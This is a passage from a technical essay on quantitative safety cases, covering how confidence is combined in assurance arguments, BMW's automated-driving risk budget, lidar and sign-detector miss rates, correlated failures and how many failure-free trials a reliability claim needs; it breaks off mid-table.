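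Both methods also penalize thoroughness, because stating a previously unstated side claim lowers the calculated confidence even though the argument is no weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby have allowed assessors to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such corrections are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

The doubts can be summed in the lidar case study by Salay and colleagues, where the detector may miss a stopped car. Three measurements have 99 percent intervals: the miss rates in normal and crowded scenes, and the share of crowded scenes. For each miss rate, only a true value above the upper limit matters, so the doubt is 0.5 percent. For the share of crowded scenes, the calculation uses both limits, so the doubt is 1 percent. The total doubt is 2 percent, leaving 98 percent confidence that all the limits hold. This figure covers only sampling error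 and assumes the intervals are accurate. However, the margin for crowded scenes is too small, so the upper limit on that miss rate has only about 95 percent confidence instead of 99.5, which lowers the joint confidence to 93 percent at best.

An author can avoid the trouble with multiplied worst cases by carrying the bounds and the doubts up separately. The linking function gives the top-level bound, the sum of the doubts gives the confidence in it, and the author applies the worst-case rule once, at the top. In the lidar example, the bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, with 2 percent doubt at face value. Even a detector that never saw a stopped car could cause these crashes only when one was ahead, which has a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻³ per frame in the case study, so the crash rate cannot exceed that figure. The worst case is then about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per frame, or 200 times the bound.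 Only the evidence that the detector is not blind makes this worst case implausible, and to get a lower one, the author has to use that evidence to support a second, weaker claim with higher confidence.

### The dispute over confidence numbers

Confidence calculated from sampling is fairly uncontroversial, but combining numbers that experts assign by judgment is disputed. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines twelve techniques for doing this. Proponents usually supported a technique with one example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example, then looked for variants that gave implausible answers. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques and concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether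 a critical system may enter service.

Bloomfield and Rushby retell several of the counterexamples. In one, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list, so the claim depends heavily on the list being complete. When confidence in the list's completeness falls from 99.9 percent to 0.01 percent, calculated confidence in safety falls only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. Another concerns techniques that average confidence in the subclaims. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent. Dividing the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent, although nobody has gathered new evidence.

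Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this criticism. They had themselves proposed the product and the sum of doubts, and they no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low figures and take little account of how the argument works. Their new method uses a different formula for each way that subclaims can support a claim. For three subclaims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 percent, the formulas give very different results:

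| How the subclaims support the claim | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, with unknown links between the doubts | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, with independent doubts | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem, weighted 50, 30 and 20 percent | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but the strongest covers everything the others do | Highest figure | 90% |
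| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

For the seven-day claim, the subclaim probabilities are still multiplied. Each subclaim assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the product is exact without assuming independence.

Their main reply to the counterexamples is that assessors should calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. They would reject an argument with a hopeless hazard list before calculating confidence in it. They also call the ten-subclaim example contrived, because a test campaign divided into ten parts would give less confidence in each part.

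This reply works for hopeless subclaims, but not for ones that are just weaker than the rest. Suppose 19 hazards each have a bound with 99 percent confidence and a twentieth has one with 80 percent. An assessor might accept all twenty as true. With equal weights, the average confidence is about 98 percent, but the argument supports the total only if all twenty bounds hold, and the chance of that is at most 80 percent. An average can be right for a different question, such as how likely the system is to cope with whichever hazard comes next. For a numerical top-level claim that adds up the bounds, summing the doubts is safer.

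The new method also has a counterexample. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and that a separate analysis gives 90 percent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. They then multiply this by 90 percent confidence in the side claim that the two are independent, and get 89.5 percent. So adding the analysis leaves the assessor less confident than testing alone would. Even if the independence claim is false, the assessor should still have 95 percent confidence from testing, as their formula for overlapping evidence implies.

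*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes each claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An assessor can then distinguish a claim with no evidence from one with strong evidence on both sides, whereas a single figure of 50 percent could mean either. The worked example assumes complete belief in all the evidence but 5 percent uncertainty in each step, which gives the top-level claim a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With more realistic evidence, the belief is 0.74, the disbelief 0.05 and the uncertainty 0.21.

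The formulas treat a premise as necessary in this example, so the conclusion would correctly fail if the hazard list did. But Herd and colleagues don't discuss Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and they acknowledge that evidence often violates their independence assumption, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. Bloomfield and Rushby think methods of this family fit their approach badly because these methods try to judge an argument's soundness and strength in one calculation.

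Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose marking each claim as true, false or uncertain instead of giving it a probability. They warn that a probability can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. A claim counts as true or false only if strong knowledge supports it or someone can reliably control it. If the justification for a step is uncertain, so is the conclusion. The method, which they have not yet tested on real cases, would stop an author from offsetting a weak subclaim by averaging it with stronger ones. But it doesn't help an author decide how much margin to add to a bound, because a claim with 2 percent doubt and one with 0.01 percent could both count as true.

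The disputed numbers are often no better than guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses repeatable by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their forecasts in rounds. The models estimated a 71 percent probability that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, with a standard deviation of 6 points over ten runs. On a selected set of forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus. That is some evidence for the method, but the panel could give similar answers in every run and still be wrong, and forecasting questions with known answers may be easier than judging doubts about a safety case.

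Even rough numbers can show where an argument is weak. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) defend them in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* because an assessor can vary the confidence in each element and see which one changes the result most. Their technique is one of the three for which Graydon and Holloway found no counterexample. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with invented figures, in which an incorrect program passes its tests 33 percent of the time, largely because the method of judging test results is unreliable. Requiring a testable specification first reduces this to 13 percent. The exact percentages mean little, but comparing them shows developers which part of the process needs work.

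### The chance that the argument is flawed

Every method so far takes the structure of the argument as given. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg consider the chance that the argument itself is wrong, because of a false theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the calculations. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A report that calculates a tiny risk gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

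$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if it is. The reader's probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. This calculation has the same form as the worst-case rule with a ceiling, but it uses best estimates where the rule uses upper limits.

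The chance that the argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a study that found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Published papers on safety cases also contain mistakes, including small ones in the formulas and figures of Kläs, Salay, Gleirscher and their colleagues, though none of these overturns a conclusion.

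When the calculated risk is one in a billion, correcting a flaw will almost always raise it, because there is very little room below that figure and a great deal above. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. For the same reason, the problem hardly affects moderate risks. A one-in-a-million allowance for flaws makes no practical difference to a stop-sign detector that may miss one sign in 500, but it is a thousand times an aviation target of 10⁻⁹.

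Another objection is that the situation is hopeless because any argument might be flawed, including one about the chance of flaws. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own errors. An author can include a known doubt in the case, as a subclaim or a wider margin, but someone outside has to judge the chance of a mistake anywhere in the case. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion can still reduce the doubt. If each argument has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the two arguments share a dataset or a hazard list, one error can undermine both, so the second may add very little.

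## Comparing the estimate with the target and deciding what to do

Developers decide whether they can release a self-driving car by comparing the target they set before testing with the estimate they build from the results. BMW made this comparison for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when alerted. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* illustrates the method with examples, but BMW warns that it chose them for clarity and that they are somewhat less realistic as a result, especially in the numbers, so none of the figures below describes the actual car.

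### From human driving to a sensor requirement

BMW's limit comes from human drivers. If λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving, the system has to satisfy

$$k_s\,\lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}}$$

where k_s is a safety factor greater than 1. This has to hold separately for light-or-worse, severe-or-worse and fatal injuries. In the example, people driving in the same conditions have 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The human rate is therefore 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe or fatal injuries and 10⁻⁸ for deaths alone.

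BMW then lists hazard scenarios and reserves a provisional share of the limit for each one that needs attention. One that doesn't is a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. Even if the car never reacted, this would seriously or fatally injure someone about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, which is 0.4 percent of the human rate, so BMW accepts the risk. In the example, the developers drop automatic lane changes because the feature would require a failure rate that looks unachievable with the planned sensors.

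The main example is a partly blocked lane. The vehicle ahead steers around another that has stopped between two lanes, and BMW's car will hit the stopped vehicle unless it brakes. This happens once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour, and one collision in ten is fatal. BMW allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate. The car may therefore fail to react with a probability of at most

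$$p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

BMW would need about two million encounters without a failure to reach an estimate this low by testing the whole car. At one encounter every 50 hours, that would take 100 million hours of driving. The design therefore uses a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own software, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. This rule also prevents a single false detection from triggering emergency braking.

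Suppose that in 1,000 representative encounters the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. BMW estimates each miss probability by its posterior mean, which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss is

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Without considering the system's internal design, BMW would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate, so the voting design reduces the data needed about a hundredfold.

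This estimate is 22 times the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the same formula, the design would meet the target if each sensor completed about 2,450 encounters without a miss. BMW later prints the example's three miss probabilities ten times too low, for example as 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³. A reader who put those figures into the formula would get 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and wrongly conclude that 1,000 encounters were enough.

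The saving also depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If one encounter in two million blinds two sensors at once, those encounters alone use up the whole allowance, and a test of 2,450 encounters would almost never include one. BMW trains the three channels on separate datasets to make shared failures less likely. But it notes that radar and lidar can both be poor at distinguishing stationary objects from the background, which matters here because the vehicle blocking the lane is stationary.

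### The estimate from simulation

For its estimate of the remaining risk, BMW replaces the voting formula with a model that includes some of these shared causes. A simulation draws 100,000 random encounters. Each has a speed for the car, a position for the stopped vehicle and a detection distance for each sensor, all based on fleet data and track tests. The car starts to brake after the second sensor has detected the obstacle. If it is traveling at speed v₀, brakes at rate a and has distance d left when braking starts, it hits the obstacle at

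$$v_{\text{crash}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

A car that brakes from 60 km/h at BMW's rate of 7 m/s² with 15 meters left hits at about 30 km/h. A model that counted late detection as complete failure would put the impact speed at 60 km/h. An injury model based on accident data converts each impact speed into a probability of injury, and the estimate is the average of these probabilities over all the encounters.

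In the example, an encounter leads to a severe or fatal injury with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. At 0.02 encounters per hour, the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The simulation's 95 percent interval is about ±19 percent, so a longer run would not bring the estimate down to the human rate.

That interval covers only the randomness of the draws, not how far the inputs could be wrong. Because BMW uses posterior means for failure probabilities, the result is not an upper estimate of the kind that Salay and colleagues describe. In the voting example, replacing each posterior mean with a 95 percent upper bound raises the answer from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. A mean can reasonably be compared with a limit on average harm, but it doesn't show how likely the car is to exceed that limit.

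To find a remedy, BMW looked at which inputs were associated with the worst simulated outcomes. More accurate braking control would barely help. Most of the risk came from high speed, which shortens the detection distance of all three sensors and lengthens the braking distance. BMW rejected a lower top speed because drivers could then seldom use the system. It also rejected removing a filter that delays detection, because the filter prevents false braking. Fleet data showed that vehicles usually stop between lanes when the next lane is congested. BMW therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, setting the limit so that total risk stayed within the budget.

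### Matching units and events

The lidar case study by Salay and colleagues gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame for running into a stopped car, while BMW's human rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At ten frames a second, the lidar bound is about 8 × 10⁻³ per hour, more than 50,000 times the human rate.

The comparison is still unfair because the lidar bound covers every crash, while the human rate covers only severe and fatal injuries. The driving conditions also differ, with a small city in one case and a motorway traffic jam in the other.

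### When the estimate is too high

Calculating a best estimate alongside the upper estimate helps developers decide what to do. If the best estimate is already above the target, the component is probably not good enough. If only the upper estimate is above it, the component may be good enough, with too little evidence to show it.

Using measured rates instead of upper limits lowers the lidar figure from 8 × 10⁻³ to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour. If the target were 10⁻³ per hour, the developers should start by collecting more data. If it were 10⁻⁷, even the best estimate would be more than 400 times too high, and more testing would almost certainly not help.

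| Option | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the component | The best estimate exceeds the target | Earlier braking for real obstacles can mean more false braking |
| Gather data | Only the upper estimate exceeds the target | New data can raise the estimate |
| Refine the model | One cautious assumption accounts for much of the estimate | Developers may correct only the assumptions that count against them |
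| Move budget | Another scenario needs less than its share | Two teams may both count on the same spare budget |
| Restrict use | A few conditions account for most of the risk | The limit may become stricter as well |

If a carmaker stops its system from operating in rain, the system's estimated risk falls. But a limit based on human drivers should fall too, because people also crash less in dry weather. BMW therefore reassesses the hazards after any such change.

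Refining the model requires the most discipline. BMW advises developers to find the cautious assumptions that add most to the estimate, replace those with more realistic ones and leave the rest alone. In the lidar case study, an obvious candidate is the assumption that every sequence of 14 misses ends in a crash, which developers could replace with a crash rate measured in simulation. Even if each correction is well justified, developers who stop as soon as the estimate drops below the target will have examined the pessimistic assumptions closely and the optimistic ones hardly at all. They should give the independence of the sensors' misses, for example, at least as much attention as the crash rate.

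BMW reports that its estimates fell steadily during development, except for occasional rises when data replaced an early assumption. It considers the process complete once the models include all the relevant evidence and the total meets the limit. Both conditions are necessary because the total may fall below the limit before later data raise it again.

### Slack, and changes to the target

If the estimate is below the target, the developers can keep the difference as a margin for future changes, give it to a scenario that exceeds its share of the target, or relax a restriction that makes the system less useful. BMW expects to move shares between scenarios, within limits, as it learns how the system performs.

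The slack is the gap between the target and the upper estimate. Suppose the target for the lidar example were 0.010 crashes per hour. The upper estimate is 0.008, so the developers could accept changes that raise it by up to 0.002. The gap between the target and the best estimate is almost as large as the target itself, but most of it shouldn't count as slack because it allows for the possibility that the detector did well in the test by luck.

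Comparing the estimate with the target is uninformative if the developers raise the target whenever the estimate exceeds it, because the system then always passes. Carmakers have some opportunity to do this. An EU regulation quoted in *Risk Management Core* requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define the acceptance criteria and derive its validation targets from them, so one company can be responsible for both the target and the estimate. It helps to record the target and the reasons for it before testing starts, and to have someone outside the development team approve any change.

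Some changes to a target are legitimate. For example, a review of the whole plant justified a weaker target for Sizewell B's shutdown software. The review would have been just as good a reason for the change if the software had tested well. Being unable to show the original figure would not have justified the change.

Working back from the target to an estimate also guarantees that the estimate meets the target. BMW's 5 × 10⁻⁷ is a requirement calculated from the budget. If someone entered it into the model as the car's actual failure probability, the result would be exactly 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, however bad the sensors were. Feynman noticed this confusion at NASA. Choosing a speed limit to fit the budget, as BMW did, is different because it changes how the car drives. The developers still have to check that the slower car is as safe as the model predicts.

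### Ranking what contributes to the risk

Developers also use an estimate to decide what to work on next, and here a conservative estimate can mislead them. The lidar case study has separate figures for normal and crowded scenes. Salay and colleagues give the contributions based on upper limits. The contributions based on measured rates are a recalculation from their data with the same formula:

| | Contribution with upper limits | Share | Contribution with measured rates | Share |
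|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scenes | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.4% |
| Crowded scenes | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 89% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6% |

The order reverses completely, since it was the small sample of crowded scenes that inflated their share of the bound.

Each ranking is right for a different purpose. To prove a lower number, the developers should test more crowded scenes. If they tested 1,479 crowded frames, as many as they had of normal ones, and the detector again missed 4.5 percent, the bound would fall almost ninefold without any change to the detector. A detector that never missed a car in normal scenes would lower the current bound by only 11 percent. Even so, developers who want to prevent crashes should probably improve the detector in normal scenes first. This is uncertain because three misses in 67 frames is weak evidence that crowded scenes are no harder.

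A ranking also depends on what it measures. Advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, make this point about plant components in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*. BMW's three sensors can illustrate it. Here is the probability that the car fails to brake if one sensor were perfect or missed everything, compared with 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ as designed:

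| Sensor | Misses in 1,000 encounters | If it never missed | If it always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Sensor 3 offers the most room for improvement, while losing sensor 1 would do the most damage. With so few misses, the order of the sensors could easily be due to chance. The advisers also warn that parts which seem unimportant individually can matter as a group. The car can still brake after losing any one sensor, but not after losing two, so a fault that affects several sensors should have its own entry in the ranking.

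### Conservative or realistic estimates

The NRC has dealt with the same tension for decades. Its traditional rules require a reactor to withstand a fixed set of accidents with a safety margin, mostly without calculating how likely each accident is. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic analysis. In *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the NRC adopted the policy that such analyses should be "as realistic as practicable" when they support its decisions. It wanted to focus on the hazards that matter most and remove unnecessary conservatism from its requirements. The policy still appears on its list of *Commission Policy Statements*.

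The argument for realistic estimates is that conservative margins are rarely the same size for every hazard. If one hazard's estimate includes a 170-fold margin, as in the lidar case study, and another's includes none, the ranking mostly reflects differences in caution. Excessive caution also costs money. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a British guide from the Nuclear Institute, lists symptoms of it, such as a safety case that is larger and more complex than anyone expected and that reports many shortfalls when a similar plant elsewhere has few or none.

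A realistic estimate can look reassuring only because nobody has tested much. A sensor with no misses in ten encounters has a best-estimate miss rate of zero and would come last in any ranking by that estimate, although its 95 percent upper bound is 26 percent. Motives are also a concern. One commenter on NRC's draft policy thought it was biased towards deregulation, while another feared an extra layer of rules. NRC replied that the analyses could justify adding requirements as well as removing them.

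Carmakers should be careful about borrowing the policy, because NRC intended realistic estimates to complement traditional margins and defense in depth, under which safety does not depend entirely on any single barrier. If a best estimate turns out too low, the other protections are still there. A safety case supported only by one calculated crash rate has no such protection, so its claim needs to use the upper estimate.

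The NRC also allows conservative methods. Slides by William Reckley for the American Nuclear Society, *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026), quote the explanatory text of the NRC's newer Part 53 licensing rules. That text says applicants should use measures that approximate the total risk, but may use bounding or simplified methods for any hazard if they can justify them technically. This seems sensible for cars as well. A rough upper bound is enough for a falling tree, but hazards near the top of the list need both a best estimate and an upper estimate.

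### Sensitivity in each direction

In the lidar case study, a crash requires at least 14 misses in 55 frames. Recalculating the binomial formula for several miss rates shows how quickly the result grows:

| Miss rate per frame | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|
| 0.052 (measured in normal scenes) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.055 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.060 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.067 (upper limit in normal scenes) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |

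Raising the miss rate by 29 percent, from 0.052 to 0.067, multiplies the result by 19. Someone making an estimate therefore needs to know the miss rate very precisely.

A developer who starts from a target uses the same formula in reverse, so a large change in the target produces only a small change in the permitted miss rate. If the permitted probability is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, the detector may miss at most 6.7 percent of frames. Making the target ten times stricter lowers that limit only to about 5.5 percent, a reduction of 18 percent. The choice between a target of 10⁻⁷ and one of 10⁻⁸ may therefore make surprisingly little difference to the people training the detector.

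This leniency comes entirely from the assumption that misses are independent. If a detector that misses a car once keeps missing it in every frame, the probability of 14 misses equals the probability of one. A tenfold stricter target then requires a tenfold lower miss rate. Someone should check how the detector's misses cluster before telling a team that a much stricter target needs only a slightly better detector.

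### After retraining

Developers retrain a perception component often, for example when they have collected new images or the surroundings have changed. The template by Salay and colleagues calls for new evidence only on single-frame errors, but in practice developers should look at more than that:

| Part of the argument | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Error rates on single frames | Measure them again in every condition |
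| Conditions that make detection harder | Check whether the new version has different weak points |
| Formula linking frames to sequences | Check whether misses cluster more than before |
| Crash rate | Keep it if it is set to 1, otherwise repeat the simulations with the new errors |
| Exposure to each driving situation | Keep it unless the car now drives differently |
| Residual term | Check for kinds of error that the old version did not make |

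Much of this work can use old recordings. BMW stores the raw sensor data from its track tests and runs each new software version on it instead of repeating the tests. New sensors require new recordings. When developers reuse one test set many times, they gradually tune the component to it, even if they never train on it. BMW recommends restricting developers' access to the data it uses for validation.

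A test can also be too small to show that a new version is worse. Suppose retraining raises the true miss rate in normal scenes from 5.2 to 6.0 percent. On 1,479 frames, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, yet according to the formula it makes a dangerous sequence more than five times as likely. Running both versions on the same frames helps, because the developers can look at the cars that only one version missed.

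If the top-level number is a target, it stays the same after retraining, and the developers only have to show that the new version still meets its share of the target. If the number is an estimate, each version has its own, and the safety case for the whole car has to use the estimate for the correct version. A carmaker that retrains every month may therefore prefer to make the top-level claim a fixed limit, set far enough above the estimate to allow for ordinary changes, and keep the latest estimate at a lower level of the safety case as evidence that the limit holds.

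## Checking that the number holds

When a safety case has a fixed limit as its top-level target and an estimate beneath it as evidence, a reviewer has to check both numbers. The target can be too lenient, or developers can divide it badly or fail to meet it, while the estimate can be too low.

### Two checklists

For a target, the reviewer needs to answer these questions:

| Question | What to do | Sign of trouble |
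|---|---|---|
| Is the target justified? | Find its source, and check that it covers the same event, unit and conditions as the claim | Someone relaxed it after seeing test results |
| Do the budgets fit within it? | Put all of them into the linking function, along with the residual term, and compare the result with the target | Two hazards share one budget, or unlisted hazards have none |
| Does each part pass a test against its limit? | Compare the part's budget with the upper limit from the test, not with the measured rate | The test measures something easier than the limit describes |

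For an estimate, the questions are about the calculation:

| Question | What to do | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Is each leaf number an upper bound? | Recalculate it from the raw counts, using an exact method if there were few failures | The number is an average or a best estimate |
| Is the linking function right? | Try extreme inputs, such as a part that always fails, and see whether the result makes sense | The estimated risk falls when a failure rate rises |
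| Are the hazards complete? | Look for accidents and near misses in similar systems that fit none of the listed hazards | The residual term is just whatever was left of the target |

Showing that a part meets its limit requires an estimate, so a reviewer who reaches the last row of the first table also needs the second table.

Under either reading, the reviewer should ask whether failures that the formula treats as independent could share a cause, whether the test data resemble real use, and whether anything has changed since the test. In the worked examples, shared causes undermine the number most.

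### Missed images and missed signs

Pai's sign detector for taxiing aircraft is allowed at most one missed warning to the crew per 5,000 signs. From this limit, Pai calculated that the neural network is allowed to miss at most 10 percent of images, using a binomial formula that treats the 12 images of each sign as independent.

The network's errors on successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. The camera films the same sign throughout the approach, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image. If dirt hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

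Pai gives two reasons why the requirements are valid anyway. One is that the formula is used only to define them, and testers have to use realistic sequences of images to verify that the detector meets them. The other is that random misses lie between the best behavior, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. Pai concludes that requirements based on random misses are the "tolerable worst-case", and that a detector verified to meet them will also meet the limit on missed signs.

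This conclusion can be false if testers check only the requirement on images. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images of that sign, and detects the other signs in every image. It then misses 10 percent of images, which the requirement allows, but it also fails to warn about 10 percent of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

Much weaker clustering is enough to break the limit. Betschinske and colleagues describe the beta-binomial model, an extension of the binomial formula that researchers have used for sensors with related errors. In the sign detector's case, it lets the miss rate vary from sign to sign around an average of 10 percent. A recalculation with this model gives the following results:

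| Correlation between misses of the same sign | Share of signs without a warning | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 times |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 times |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

A correlation of only 0.01 uses up almost all the margin that Pai gained by requiring 10 percent instead of 12.4.

The requirement on images can also be too strict. A network that missed six of the twelve images of every sign would still trigger every warning, because the software needs only six detections per sign.

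Pai's other reason is sound, because the limit on missed signs remains a separate requirement that testers have to verify on realistic data, and that test has to count signs. A detector with a true miss rate of one sign in 5,000 would have a 5 percent chance of detecting about 15,000 signs in a row, so a run of that length without a miss supports the limit with 95 percent confidence. At two signs per flight, this takes about 7,500 flights, which is practical for an airline. The signs need to be varied, since repeated approaches to the same few signs add much less evidence.

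Pai's test on 26,393 images is no substitute. The figure comes from rearranging Hoeffding's inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding that difference. With Pai's values of ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7.601/0.000288, or 26,393 images after rounding up. Pai notes that this figure is pessimistic because the inequality makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. A normal approximation would require about 6,800 images.

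Both figures assume that the images are independent. At 12 images per sign, the 26,393 images show only about 2,200 signs. If the network detects each sign in all of its images or in none, the test has about 2,200 independent results, and the margin grows from 0.012 to 0.042. Even if the detector warned about every sign, the test would support only the claim that it misses at most one sign in about 730.

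### The stopped car again

The lidar estimate, for a detector that may miss a stopped car ahead, also assumes that misses are independent. Its upper limit for crowded scenes is too low because it relies on a normal approximation with only about three misses in 67 frames. Salay and colleagues justify the approximation by saying it works for more than 30 frames, but it also needs a reasonable number of misses.

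An exact 99 percent interval extends up to the miss rate at which three or fewer misses in 67 frames would have a probability of only 0.5 percent. That rate is 0.154. Here is a recalculation of the estimate with it, leaving everything else unchanged:

| | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the miss rate in crowded scenes | 0.110 | 0.154 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in crowded scenes | 2.06 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻² |
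| Contribution of crowded scenes | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Bound per frame | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Crashes per hour | 0.008 | 0.13 |

The bound rises sixteenfold, from one crash in 126 hours to about one in 8 hours. It rises only eightfold with a one-sided limit, which leaves 1 percent of doubt above it instead of half a percent. Either way, three misses are far too few to support the published figure at the stated confidence.

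Clustering could matter much more, and Salay and colleagues suggest a separate formula for unusual cars that the detector may miss in every frame. The published estimate is about one dangerous sequence of misses in 10,000 approaches. If the detector never sees one stopped car in 10,000, those cars alone would produce dangerous sequences at that rate, yet they would raise the miss rate per frame by only 0.01 percentage points. In the extreme case where every miss in the test came from such cars, the published upper limits would give a bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, 700 times the published one.

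The test scored single frames, so its results are compatible with both extremes. A test on whole approaches would distinguish them. About 30,000 approaches without a dangerous sequence would support the published figure with 95 percent confidence, and the engineers would no longer need to assume independence. If the car met a stopped car every 500 meters, as the case study assumes, this would take 15,000 kilometers, or 375 hours at top speed, which is feasible because the claim is so modest.

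### Shared causes and unrepresentative data

Failures can also be related across stages of a system. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, BMW gives the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so the car tends to detect obstacles later when it needs more room to stop. A calculation that treats detection and braking as independent can understate the risk.

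BMW's remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each cause to whatever it affects. Engineers estimate the probability of each item given its causes, so rain can affect both detection and braking in the same simulated encounter. A reviewer can check the diagram for missing arrows, but the method covers only the shared causes that someone has thought of.

Test results can reveal some of the others. In BMW's example of three sensors and 1,000 encounters, independent sensors with so few misses would almost never miss the same obstacle, so one joint miss would be a strong warning that they aren't independent. Finding no joint misses is weak evidence of independence, because it shows with 95 percent confidence only that they occur in at most 3 encounters in 1,000. That bound is 6,000 times higher than the failure rate the example allows for the car, which is 5 encounters in 10 million.

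The same difficulty arises for software. Developers sometimes try to make a program more reliable by having separate teams write several versions, which then vote on the output. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which experiments cannot establish at the reliability required. Redundancy can still make a system safer, but if a safety case multiplies two small probabilities, the reviewer should ask what evidence supports the product as well as each factor.

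Unrepresentative data cause a different kind of error, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose the sign detector misses 8 percent of images in clear weather and 40 percent in fog. If 5 percent of the test images show fog, the measured miss rate is 9.6 percent and the network passes. At an airport where 15 percent of images show fog, the miss rate is 12.8 percent, which is above even the 12.4 percent that Pai's formula allows. The statistical margin doesn't cover this increase because it covers only chance variation in drawing images from the same mix. The reviewer therefore needs the miss rate for each condition and a separate source, such as weather records, for how common each condition is.

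### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Testing the whole system avoids the linking function. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − α that the probability is no higher than p, testers need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p}$$

At 95 percent confidence, −ln α is about 3, so the number of trials is roughly three divided by the claimed limit.

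| Claimed limit | Failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence | For 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
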